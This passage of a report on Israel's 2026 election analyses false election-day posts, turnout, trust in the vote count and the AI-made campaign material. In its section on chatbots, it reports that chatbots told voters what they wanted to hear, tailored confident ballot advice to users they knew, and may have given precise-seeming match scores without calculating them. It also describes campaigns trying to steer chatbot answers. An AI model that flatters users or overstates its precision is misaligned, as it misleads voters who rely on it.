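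The crowd picture also gave no reason to prefer Netanyahu's bloc to Eisenkot's, but it might have moved voters between parties in Netanyahu's bloc. Israelis use the Yiddish cry "gevalt" for a last-minute emergency appeal in which a large party warns that disaster is near unless people vote for it and not for its smaller allies. Netanyahu made such an appeal on election day when he asked people to vote Likud, not just to vote. The Jerusalem Post reported that Likud beat its poll numbers while allies such as Shas and Otzma Yehudit fell short of theirs. This fits a late move from the allies to Likud, but it doesn't show that the picture caused the move, because voters could also have heard the appeal on the radio or from a car with a loudspeaker. A voter who switched from Otzma Yehudit to Likud didn't change the bloc's total.

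### Did alarm bring out Likud's voters?

If the posts had any effect, it was most likely on turnout, because Netanyahu was speaking mostly to people who already agreed with him and only had to go and vote.

The closest large experiment took place on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, when Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with the faces of friends who had reported voting. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked samples of users against public voting records. Those who saw the friends' faces were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message. The same reminder without the faces had no measurable effect.

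Telling people the race is close may have even less effect. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave American voters polls that made an election look closer or less close. The voters changed their estimates of how close it was, but those who expected a closer race were no more likely to vote.

Neither experiment tested a warning that a rival ethnic group was voting in large numbers. Such a warning might work better than a neutral reminder because it gives people someone to fear. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested one during a real election, so this remains the largest gap in the evidence.

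Turnout data from Israel itself could still reduce the uncertainty. If Netanyahu's posts worked, turnout should have risen faster after them in towns that usually vote Likud than in similar towns that vote for his rivals. Testing this would require hourly figures for individual polling stations, and even then the test could not separate the effect of the posts from that of Likud's other efforts that afternoon, including its phone calls.

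### An illustration: how many votes would it take?

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate. It starts from the three million views FakeReporter counted and follows the steps from a view to an extra vote. Every percentage in it is an assumption, chosen to show how much the answer depends on each step. Only one has some basis in a survey. Maariv's *לידיעת נתניהו* reported on a poll by the Jewish People Policy Institute (JPPI), a Jerusalem think tank, which found that 82% of Israelis were already certain before the election whom they would vote for. The middle column therefore treats 18% as undecided.

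| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people who saw a post | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Eligible, and hadn't yet voted | 50%: 250,000 | 60%: 600,000 | 80%: 1,600,000 |
| Undecided whether or how to vote | 10%: 25,000 | 18%: 108,000 | 30%: 480,000 |
| Moved to vote for Netanyahu's bloc | 0.5%: 125 | 2%: 2,160 | 10%: 48,000 |
| Share of one seat | 0.3% | 5% | 107% |

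One seat here means 45,000 votes. Dividing the 5.69 million valid votes by 120 seats gives about 47,000, and excluding votes for parties below the threshold lowers that slightly.

The generous column produces almost 400 times as many votes as the cautious one, though none of its assumptions looks absurd on its own, so it is easy to argue that the posts were either decisive or irrelevant. But reaching even one seat requires all the generous assumptions together, and Netanyahu's bloc was eight seats short of a majority.

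The Facebook result is a rough check on the middle column. An effect of 0.4 percentage points on 600,000 people would be 2,400 votes, close to the 2,160 in the table. The agreement is partly luck, since American users in 2010 saw their real friends rather than an invented crowd like the one Israelis saw in 2026.

The illustration also leaves out private sharing, which could add viewers, and votes cast by Arab citizens because the posts made them angry, which would reduce the net gain. The figure of 45,000 votes is an average, and a few hundred can be enough when a party is just short of its next seat or of the threshold. So a small effect could in principle have moved a seat from one party to another, but nobody could tell from the final count which votes had done it.

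### Did anything keep Arab voters at home?

Arab turnout rose, so the posts did not cause a general collapse in turnout, but they could have made the rise smaller. The Joint List was worried about complacency, but fear could also have kept people from voting, for example if they expected trouble at a polling station the prime minister had singled out or thought the authorities would treat them as suspects.

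Finding out whether the false posts affected turnout would require asking Arab citizens who didn't vote what they had seen and why they stayed at home, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who voted. No such survey seems to exist for this election. The turnout gap that Tibi described is weak evidence of an effect, because it has many older causes, including the belief that no government will let Arab parties share power.

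People at the polling station may deter voters more than pictures do. When Likud sent activists with hidden cameras in April 2019, about 49% of eligible Arab citizens voted. About 59% voted that September, after the Central Elections Committee had banned the cameras. The cameras may have kept some voters away in April, but the Arab parties had also reunited by September, which probably encouraged their supporters to vote. If some Arab polling stations had no observers from Likud or its allies in 2026, comparing turnout there with turnout at similar stations that had them would give much better evidence of intimidation than any information about the posts.

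The damaged-slips story could have deterred Netanyahu's own voters, since people have less reason to vote if they think somebody will spoil their ballot. A study from the United States offers a little evidence for this. In *Online Engagement with 2020 Election Misinformation and Turnout in the 2021 Georgia Runoff Election* (2022), Green, Hobbs and colleagues matched 40,000 Twitter users to voting records in Georgia, where Trump had claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election. Users who had liked or shared such claims were slightly less likely than expected to vote in the Senate runoff that followed. The study wasn't an experiment, so other differences between users may explain the result. Netanyahu's post also told people to check their slip and vote, which probably limited any harm to his side.

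### Do fraud claims make people distrust the count?

The research points more clearly towards harm to trust in elections. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment run after the 2018 US midterm elections. Reading politicians' baseless fraud claims lowered people's confidence in elections but not their support for democracy itself. The drop in confidence was mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and adding a fact-check did not measurably reverse it.

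In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to counter false claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil. One gave people information about how elections are protected before they saw the false claims, and the other gave them assurances from figures on the side alleging fraud. Both could raise confidence in the results.

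Israel's Central Elections Committee supplied a lot of information after the vote. Israel National News' *Election results upheld after unprecedented review* (2026) reported that officials had checked the records of about three-quarters of the 12,018 regular polling stations in six working days, compared with 43.5% after the previous election. They examined the voting materials from 350 stations in depth, including ballot papers and voter registers where necessary. They chose stations using complaints, random sampling and statistical tests for unusual voting patterns. The parties had sent 2,452 inquiries about 1,350 stations, and the public had sent 1,239 complaints.

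The committee found nothing that had changed the outcome. It did make corrections, and Israel National News ran a separate headline about nearly 1,000 votes deducted from Arab parties, about 2% of the votes needed for a seat. Such a correction is consistent with a working review, but a suspicious reader could see it as proof of fraud.

Ettinger reported that the representatives of Likud and Shas abstained when the committee's leadership voted to approve the results on 4 November. Both parties were on the accusers' side, and by abstaining they passed up the chance to tell their own voters that the count was sound. A yes vote from Likud would probably have reassured those voters more than any checks of polling stations could.

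By then the stolen-election claim had spread far beyond the election-day posts. On 29 October Likud claimed that foreign interference was aimed at a "foreign takeover of the Knesset" and the "Islamization of Israel", according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Netanyahu’s Party Claims Israeli Election Was Stolen* (2026). CNBC noted that Likud offered no evidence. People who distrusted the count in November could have been influenced by Likud's claim, Channel 14, or years of earlier accusations, so surveys taken after the vote can't isolate the effect of the false election-day posts.

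### What the surveys found

The most direct figure comes from a survey by Nimrod Nir of the Agam Institute, an Israeli research organisation, in which 67.3% of respondents rejected the claim that the election had been "stolen" (Barsky, 2026, *מחקר חדש קובע*).

The other 32.7% didn't reject the stolen-election claim, though some of them may have been unsure. The answers to another question in the same survey add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't say they were unsure. If the stolen-election question worked the same way, about a third of Israelis accepted the claim.

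It is unclear how each bloc's supporters answered, but the total gives a rough minimum for the share of Netanyahu's supporters who rejected the claim. His bloc won 44% of the seats. If the same share of respondents supported it, about a quarter of the bloc's supporters rejected the claim even if everyone who didn't reject it was also a supporter. If some of those people supported other parties, the share would be higher. So the claim probably failed to convince a substantial part of its intended audience.

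Surveys from before the vote show that distrust was already widespread, and not just on the right. In early August, Israel National News' *Survey* (2026) reported that 70% of Israelis were concerned about the election's integrity. Most supporters of each of the three main blocs thought it was in danger, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Arab, Jewish Israelis believe election integrity under threat, survey reveals*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Voice Index* (2026) reported that in August, about 63% of Jews and 43% of Arabs thought it likely that political actors in Israel would try to sway the results improperly.

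The figures don't show that trust recovered between August, when 70% worried, and November, when a third may have believed in theft. Many of those who worried beforehand probably feared that Netanyahu would interfere, so they had no reason to believe a story in which he was the victim. Distrust may have become limited to one camp and grown stronger there. Testing this would require asking the same people the same question before and after the vote, and no published survey seems to have done so.

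Other post-election surveys asked about satisfaction with the results rather than trust in them. Israel National News' *JPPI Poll* (2026) found 62% of Israelis dissatisfied on 8 November, and Walla's *הציבור לא מרוצה מהבחירות* described a sharp gap between Jews and Arabs in the same poll. The Israel Democracy Institute's survey about three weeks later found 61% dissatisfied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Most Israelis unhappy with election results but hopeful about democratic future*. Only 27% of Jews were satisfied, including 47% on the left, 18% on the right and 8% of the national religious. Overall satisfaction was 36%, which implies that roughly 80% of Arab respondents were satisfied.

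These figures mostly show who liked the outcome. A person can be unhappy with a result and still be certain that officials counted the votes correctly. Even on the left, more than half of Jewish respondents weren't satisfied, though almost nobody on the left was alleging that Arabs had stolen the election.

Optimism about democracy also tracked how each side did in the election. Overall, it rose from 45.5% in September to 51% after the election, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Plurality of Israelis Prefer an Eisenkot-Headed Government With Support of Arab Parties*. It rose from 24% to 58% on the left and fell sharply to 52% on the right. The institute thought the overall rise probably reflected the talks about a new government. Voters in many countries trust elections less when their side loses, so some of the fall on the right would probably have happened without any false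 posts. The sample was small, with 602 Jews and 151 Arabs. If it is treated as a simple random sample, the figures for Arabs could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

People who stopped trusting judges because of Netanyahu's trial may also have stopped believing Sohlberg about the ballots, because he is a Supreme Court justice as well as chair of the Central Elections Committee. In the same survey, 43% of Israelis said that recent developments in the trial had lowered their trust in the judges, while 39% said their trust had risen (Harari, 2026, in *Poll*). Among Arab citizens, 56.5% said it had risen.

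A recount can't fix every kind of distrust in the result. Harari reported that 80% of Jewish respondents agreed that crucial decisions should require a Jewish majority. Someone who holds this view can accept that every Arab vote was genuine and still object to a government that depends on those votes. Large majorities of Jewish Israelis gave similar answers in surveys long before 2026, so the false posts did not create this attitude. But the attitude may explain why the stolen-election claim found an audience so quickly, since voters who already think Arab votes shouldn't decide who governs may not check carefully whether those votes were forged.

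### When people stop believing real pictures

False pictures can also do harm by giving people an excuse to reject real ones. Researchers call the benefit to politicians the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal about a politician and then, in some versions, read that the politician had dismissed the story as misinformation. Politicians who falsely denied the story got more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. The denials worked against written reports but largely failed when participants had seen a video.

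That last finding may be out of date. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, and viewers in 2026 have much more reason to doubt what a video shows. In March, for example, many members of the public called real footage of Netanyahu fake, and the claim spread without any politician's help.

When Barari, Lucas and Munger asked participants to sort real political videos from deepfakes, Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at recognising the fakes. They differed on the real videos, because people tended to reject those that embarrassed their own side. If Israelis behave similarly, more warnings about AI could make them reject more real videos of this kind without helping them spot fakes.

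Official pictures have made this harder. In the summer, Israelis argued about retouched photographs of Netanyahu and his wife, Sara. Katzman (2026), in *The link between Netanyahu family photos, AI and Israel’s approaching election*, called the retouching marginal beside fakes that could mislead voters. The article carried a government photograph of the couple at a meeting with leaders of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, credited as digitally altered on Sara Netanyahu's behalf. Such retouching is certainly less serious than fakes that could mislead voters, but it gives people who know about it a reason to doubt other government photographs, even unaltered ones.

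There seems to be no recorded case of Israelis dismissing a genuine picture of election-day fraud or intimidation as AI-made. Such dismissals could still do harm, because rival parties depend on phone footage to catch each other cheating. If an observer filmed somebody stuffing a ballot box, the accused party could now claim the video was AI-made, and its supporters might believe it. Israel's paper ballots offer some protection, since investigators can check them without the video.

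## Was this the world's first "AI election"?

The 2026 vote was Israel's first "AI election", but probably not the world's. Israeli parties published thousands of posts they had made or altered with AI, and many voters were willing to ask a chatbot for advice. But Hungary's governing party had filled a campaign with AI-made videos six months earlier, and journalists had tentatively used the label for another country's election in 2023.

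### Where the label came from

Shwartz Altshuler, the Israel Democracy Institute researcher, made a version of the claim ten months before the vote. Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election* (2025) reported her view that Israelis would be voting for the first time without being able to tell real photos and videos from AI-generated ones. She also worried about chatbots because she expected Israelis to ask them whether to vote and for whom. An article from the Israel Democracy Institute was more cautious, saying that Israel faced a challenge to election integrity unlike any before.

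By October the claim had widened to the whole world. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتحول إلى سلاح انتخابي في إسرائيل* (2026), the Egyptian news site Veto cited Shwartz Altshuler as saying this would be the world's first election to rely on AI, and The Wall Street Journal as saying the era of AI-powered elections had begun. On election day Kennedy, writing for the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, opened with "It's being called the world's first 'AI election'", without saying who called it that. Kennedy's evidence was a survey about chatbots and a count of politicians' AI-made posts.

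An election could be called an "AI election" if parties make their campaign material with AI, if AI runs fake accounts, if voters ask chatbots how to vote, or if AI measurably changes the outcome. The first three criteria are easier to check than the last. There is no good evidence that the false election-day posts changed the outcome in Israel.

### How much of the campaign was AI-made?

The best figures come from a project at Israel's Open University, led by Anat Ben-David, which monitored the accounts of parties and candidates for AI use. In late August, Weisberg (2026) announced in *ליברמן ואיזנקוט רוכבים על סוס?* that Globes would publish the project's findings every week. By election day the researchers had analysed more than 50,000 posts and found AI in almost 15% of them. According to Kennedy, Likud used it in just under a third of its posts and Netanyahu in more than a quarter of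 his.

Kennedy called all of these posts "deepfakes", which is probably too strong. Veto said the same research counted posts created or altered with AI. That could include a cartoon or an invented background, neither of which shows a real person doing something that never happened.

Veto also reported that Likud was responsible for 46% of the AI posts. If that figure and Kennedy's cover roughly the same material, Likud published about a fifth of all the posts, and everyone else used AI in about one post in ten. So Likud was far ahead in using AI, but AI would have been a normal part of the campaign even without Likud's posts.

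Mauricio Lapchik, who ran the Joint List's Hebrew-language campaign, complained that technology was "deepening an already unequal playing field", in an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026). Likud's 46% suggests that image generators did not even things out. They let a small party make a video that once needed actors and a crew, but a party with more staff can make more AI videos and test which ones people share.

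### Satire and forgery

Most of the campaign's well-known AI items were obvious fakes. On 29 April, shortly after Bennett and Lapid announced they would run together, Netanyahu posted a video in which the two men embrace and then peel off their faces to reveal Mansour Abbas and Ahmad Tibi. The video had more than a million views within about a week, according to The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon*. Likud also posted a picture of Bennett and Lapid as children in the back seat of a car, with Abbas driving.

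The correction that X users added to the mask video shows how they understood it. The New Arab's *Israel PM Netanyahu posts AI video of political rivals transforming into Palestinians* (2026) reported that users disputed the video's message in the top Hebrew note, pointing out that Netanyahu had been the first to propose that Abbas join a government, but did not mention that the scene was invented. Other users objected that the note accepted the video's premise that working with Arab politicians is shameful.

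Netanyahu's opponents made the same kind of joke about him. In February Liberman posted an AI-generated picture of Netanyahu holding hands with Abbas in front of heart-shaped flowers, with the caption "Happy Valentine's Day". Both men then used real photographs as evidence. Netanyahu replied with one of Liberman meeting Abbas, and Liberman shared ten posts of Netanyahu with Arab leaders since the 1990s, including Yasser Arafat.

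Benny Gantz published a video in which Netanyahu passes a soldier and embraces Yitzhak Goldknopf, an ultra-Orthodox politician. The joke was about ultra-Orthodox men's exemption from military service. The scene closely resembles Likud's July video of Eisenkot and Abbas. Kennedy also described an AI-made Eisenkot carrying a baby with Abbas's face. Globes illustrated its article about the monitoring project with a picture of Eisenkot and Liberman on a Trojan horse, with a caption saying the scene had not happened.

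A smaller number of items could deceive people. Likud's picture from January, which showed Bennett and Lapid celebrating with Arab politicians, their clasped hands raised, was the first to cause a scandal. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, it reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes, before people knew it was false. Bennett called it a "malicious forgery" and went to the police. Smotrich's video of Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas and the Sakhnin picture could also deceive. None of the three shows anything impossible, and all could pass for news photographs or footage.

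Some posts mixed real and AI-generated material. In one video on Netanyahu's X account, an AI-generated Trump and Netanyahu laugh uncontrollably, and then real footage shows bombs falling on Iran. The laughter is plainly a joke, but viewers can't easily tell where the AI-generated part ends.

Satire can also mislead people who know the scene is fake. Arik Rudnitzky, who studies Arab society at the Israel Democracy Institute, told The Forward that AI makes such messages more visceral: "It looks real, it goes straight to the back of your mind". He thought the spring videos targeted Bennett rather than Arab voters. By election day that had changed, and the Sakhnin picture presented the crowd as the threat.

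AI-made campaign material was therefore plentiful in Israel, but the evidence that AI ran fake accounts is weaker. FakeReporter found AI-generated profile pictures on many accounts but only suspected that AI had written their comments. Al Jazeera cited a Haaretz report that dozens of bots created to undermine Iran's government were now promoting Netanyahu, but this doesn't show that AI ran them. Fake accounts were also active before the 2022 election, so their presence in 2026 doesn't make that election a first.

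### How many Israelis wanted a chatbot's advice?

The most quoted figure, that a quarter of Israelis were considering asking AI how to vote, comes from a survey that the Israel Internet Association, a non-profit, released on 30 August. The polling company Geocartography questioned 1,005 internet users aged 18 and over, in a sample meant to represent both Jews and Arabs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, according to JNS's *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*.

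The survey question was broader than most headlines suggested. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows*, the 25% were considering or intending to use "artificial intelligence tools or another online service", which could include an ordinary website that matches a user's opinions with party platforms. Kennedy reported the figure as if it covered only chatbots. People who were considering using these services in August may not have done so by October, and a sample of internet users leaves out Israelis who stay offline, including some ultra-Orthodox voters.

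In the same survey, about 71% of respondents said they encountered false information about the election frequently or occasionally, and about 15% said they had not encountered any. Among respondents on the right, 73.3% reported encountering it at least occasionally, compared with 69.5% in the centre and 68.9% on the left. Differences this small could easily come from sampling. Respondents decided for themselves what was false, so the three camps did not necessarily see the same false information. A Likud voter and a Yashar voter could each have been thinking of the other's campaign.

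Israelis almost certainly had the AI tools. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* reported on a 2026 study that put Instagram usage at 82%. ChatGPT came out four weeks after Israel's previous election, in November 2022, so voters could not have asked it how to vote then.

A later survey seems to show a large effect. *לא רק כלי עבודה* (Wolman, 2026) reported on 30 November that 13% of respondents in the telecommunications company Bezeq's annual report on internet use said they had changed their vote because of AI-generated content. If 13% of all voters had done so, that would be about 740,000 votes, enough for 16 seats.

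Bezeq's figure is hard to believe. In the JPPI poll, only 18% of Israelis were not certain of their choice before the election. For the figure to be right, almost three-quarters of them would have had to switch because of AI, unless many of the "certain" voters switched too. People are also poor judges of why they changed their minds. Someone who was already drifting from Shas to Likud may credit the last video they saw. And "content" could mean a chatbot's answer or a clip on Instagram, which influence people in very different ways. The figure is better evidence that many Israelis noticed AI while they were deciding than that AI changed their votes.

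### What did the chatbots tell them?

Chatoptic, an Israeli start-up that normally measures how often chatbots mention its clients' brands, ran the largest known test. It questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Gemini while posing as 26 fictional Israelis, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab voters. The Times of Israel described the results in *AI chatbots are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear*.

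According to Pavel Israelsky, one of Chatoptic's founders, the chatbots wouldn't recommend a party when asked directly, but they readily named parties when asked indirectly, such as which ones put the cost of living first. Such a refusal protects few people, since most voters would mention what they care about.

Chatoptic also analysed 7,051 quotations in the answers. Israeli news sites were the basis for 84% of the answers, while social media made up only 4% of the sources. Israelsky found this fairly reassuring, because anyone can invent posts but outsiders can't easily change a news site. That is partly true, but Channel 14 is also a news outlet, and foreign campaigns have got material into the Israeli media before. A false story on a news site could therefore end up in a chatbot's answer, with no sign of where it began.

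Two days before the vote, Kahan's *רגע לפני הקלפי* (2026) gave the same political questionnaire to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The imaginary voter wanted firm security policies together with a regional settlement, a free economy, separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all picked Yashar, B'Yachad and Yisrael Beiteinu from the 38 competing lists. ChatGPT and Claude ranked Yashar first, while Gemini put B'Yachad first, with a 92% match. Grok ranked the Democrats first and left out Yisrael Beiteinu.

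Kahan concluded that chatbots are not fully objective advisers, because each gives different weight to the same words. Some of the disagreement may have been chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently an hour later. It would take many repetitions to distinguish chance from differences in weighting. The chatbots' three first choices all belonged to Eisenkot's bloc, so a voter who trusted any of the four chatbots would have helped the same side. The choice among the three could still have mattered after the election, when Liberman's refusal to rely on Arab parties became an obstacle to forming a government.

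A vote-matching website at least uses the same published formula for everyone. A language model can produce a precise number without calculating anything, so Gemini's 92% may only look like the result of such a formula.

The answers also depended on who was asking. In a ynet column, *אפילו הצ'אט מתחנף אליי בשביל הצבעה*, Shahar (2026) found that four chatbots gave polite, cautious answers to an anonymous account but were confident about which ballot slip would suit a user they had learned about. One columnist's test is weak evidence of how often this happens. If it is common, a chatbot may mostly confirm what a voter already thinks, which would make it less of a threat to the election result but also not much use as an adviser.

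Campaigns tried to influence chatbots' answers. According to Veto's summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, some hired specialists in "generative engine optimisation", which means arranging online material so that chatbots describe a client favourably. Nobody has shown whether it worked. The Seventh Eye described a more direct method, in which a party runs its own chatbot and adapts the message to what each voter reveals in a private conversation. Experiments suggest that such conversations can persuade people better than an advertisement, and rival parties can't see them to respond.

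In October a senior official of the Central Elections Committee warned about political bias in chatbots and asked technology companies not to recommend how to vote, according to Walla's *ועדת הבחירות מזהירה* (2026). The Internet Association advised voters to use chatbots for research and comparison, and not to ask "Who should I vote for?" This is sensible, but Chatoptic's test suggests that research and recommendations are hard to separate. Many voters who ask which parties care most about the cost of living will also take the answer as a recommendation.

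### Hungary, Brazil and the United States

Fidesz, Hungary's governing party, used AI in its campaign for the April 2026 election more than any party elsewhere in the European Union had, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. Its videos showed the horrors of war and depicted the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "programme" for Magyar's party, Tisza, with invented promises such as a tax on pets. The programme was closer to the Sakhnin picture than to the mask video, because it only worked on people who thought it was real.

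In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, 73% of Hungarians said they had come across AI-generated content on social media. A similar share of respondents to the Israeli survey, about 74%, had seen AI used to harm or defame somebody (about 48% frequently or occasionally, and another 26% rarely). The questions were different, since the Israeli one wasn't limited to politics, but these results don't suggest that Israelis were exposed to much more AI-generated content than Hungarians.

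In the Hungarian survey, 37% of respondents said they had at some point believed manipulated content was real. The true share is probably higher, because people who never discovered their mistake would have said no.

Krekó and colleagues thought Fidesz lost partly because voters disliked the method, as 90% of respondents considered such use of AI in politics entirely unacceptable. But people often condemn negative campaigning and respond to it anyway. The other reasons the researchers gave, a trusted challenger and a campaign about healthcare and corruption, seem at least as important. In Israel, the party that used AI most won the most seats, but its bloc lost its majority, so neither country's election shows clearly whether AI wins votes.

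Brazil also voted in October 2026, before Israel. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* describes a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP, which found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June, before the official campaign began. Detection tools often failed to identify them. The Brazilian study counted only items that had spread widely, whoever made them, while the Open University counted all the AI posts that politicians published in Israel, 7,500 in total, so the numbers don't show which country had more.

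The United States held its midterm elections a week after Israel's vote, too late to affect a claim to have been first, but they give some idea of how unusual Israelis' interest in chatbots was. In October the Pew Research Center found that about 8% of Americans, and 11% of those under 50, were using chatbots for information about the election, Kahan reported. Of that 8%, 40% asked for a recommendation, or about 3% of Americans. The Israeli figure of 25% is not directly comparable, because it measured people who were thinking about asking for one and included other online services. A fair comparison would need the same question in both countries.

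### The case for the label, and against it

Newspapers had used the label before. In November 2023 a New York Times headline asked whether Argentina's presidential race was "the First A.I. Election", after both leading campaigns published AI-made pictures. Commentators then applied the phrase to the 2024 American election, when New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake Joe Biden voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. In Slovakia, a fake recording on the eve of the 2023 election raised suspicions of fraud that persisted after it was exposed as fake. Krekó and colleagues thought that such recordings might have moved voters towards the winning party, Smer. If an "AI election" is one in which AI affected the result, the term fits Slovakia's election better than Israel's, although nobody has proved such an effect in either country.

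Warnings about AI in elections have also been wrong before. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the effects predicted for 2024 had not arrived, and that traditional influences had mattered much more. Generators have improved since then, but Israel's experience mostly fits this conclusion. The cash-truck story and the claims about damaged slips and turnout needed no AI, and it is not certain that Likud used AI to make its picture of Bennett and Lapid.

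According to Al Jazeera, Likud encouraged supporters to download Victory 26, an app that showed activists where turnout was low so they could find people who hadn't voted. It may have been the software that mattered most on election day. Parties have done the same thing with paper lists and telephones for decades.

Still, the label has some basis, because AI had a broader role in Israel's election than in Argentina's or Slovakia's, where it supplied some striking pictures and recordings in otherwise familiar campaigns. Israel's prime minister used AI in more than a quarter of his posts, a new law set the size of the warning parties had to put on synthetic pictures, and voters could ask questions of AI chatbots that some campaigns were trying to influence. Dana Mazia of Bright Data, a company involved in a tool for detecting AI in campaign videos, told CTech that the election would be unlike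 any before it because of AI's central role in people's lives, "unlike the 2022 elections". Her comparison with 2022, Israel's previous election, is hard to dispute.
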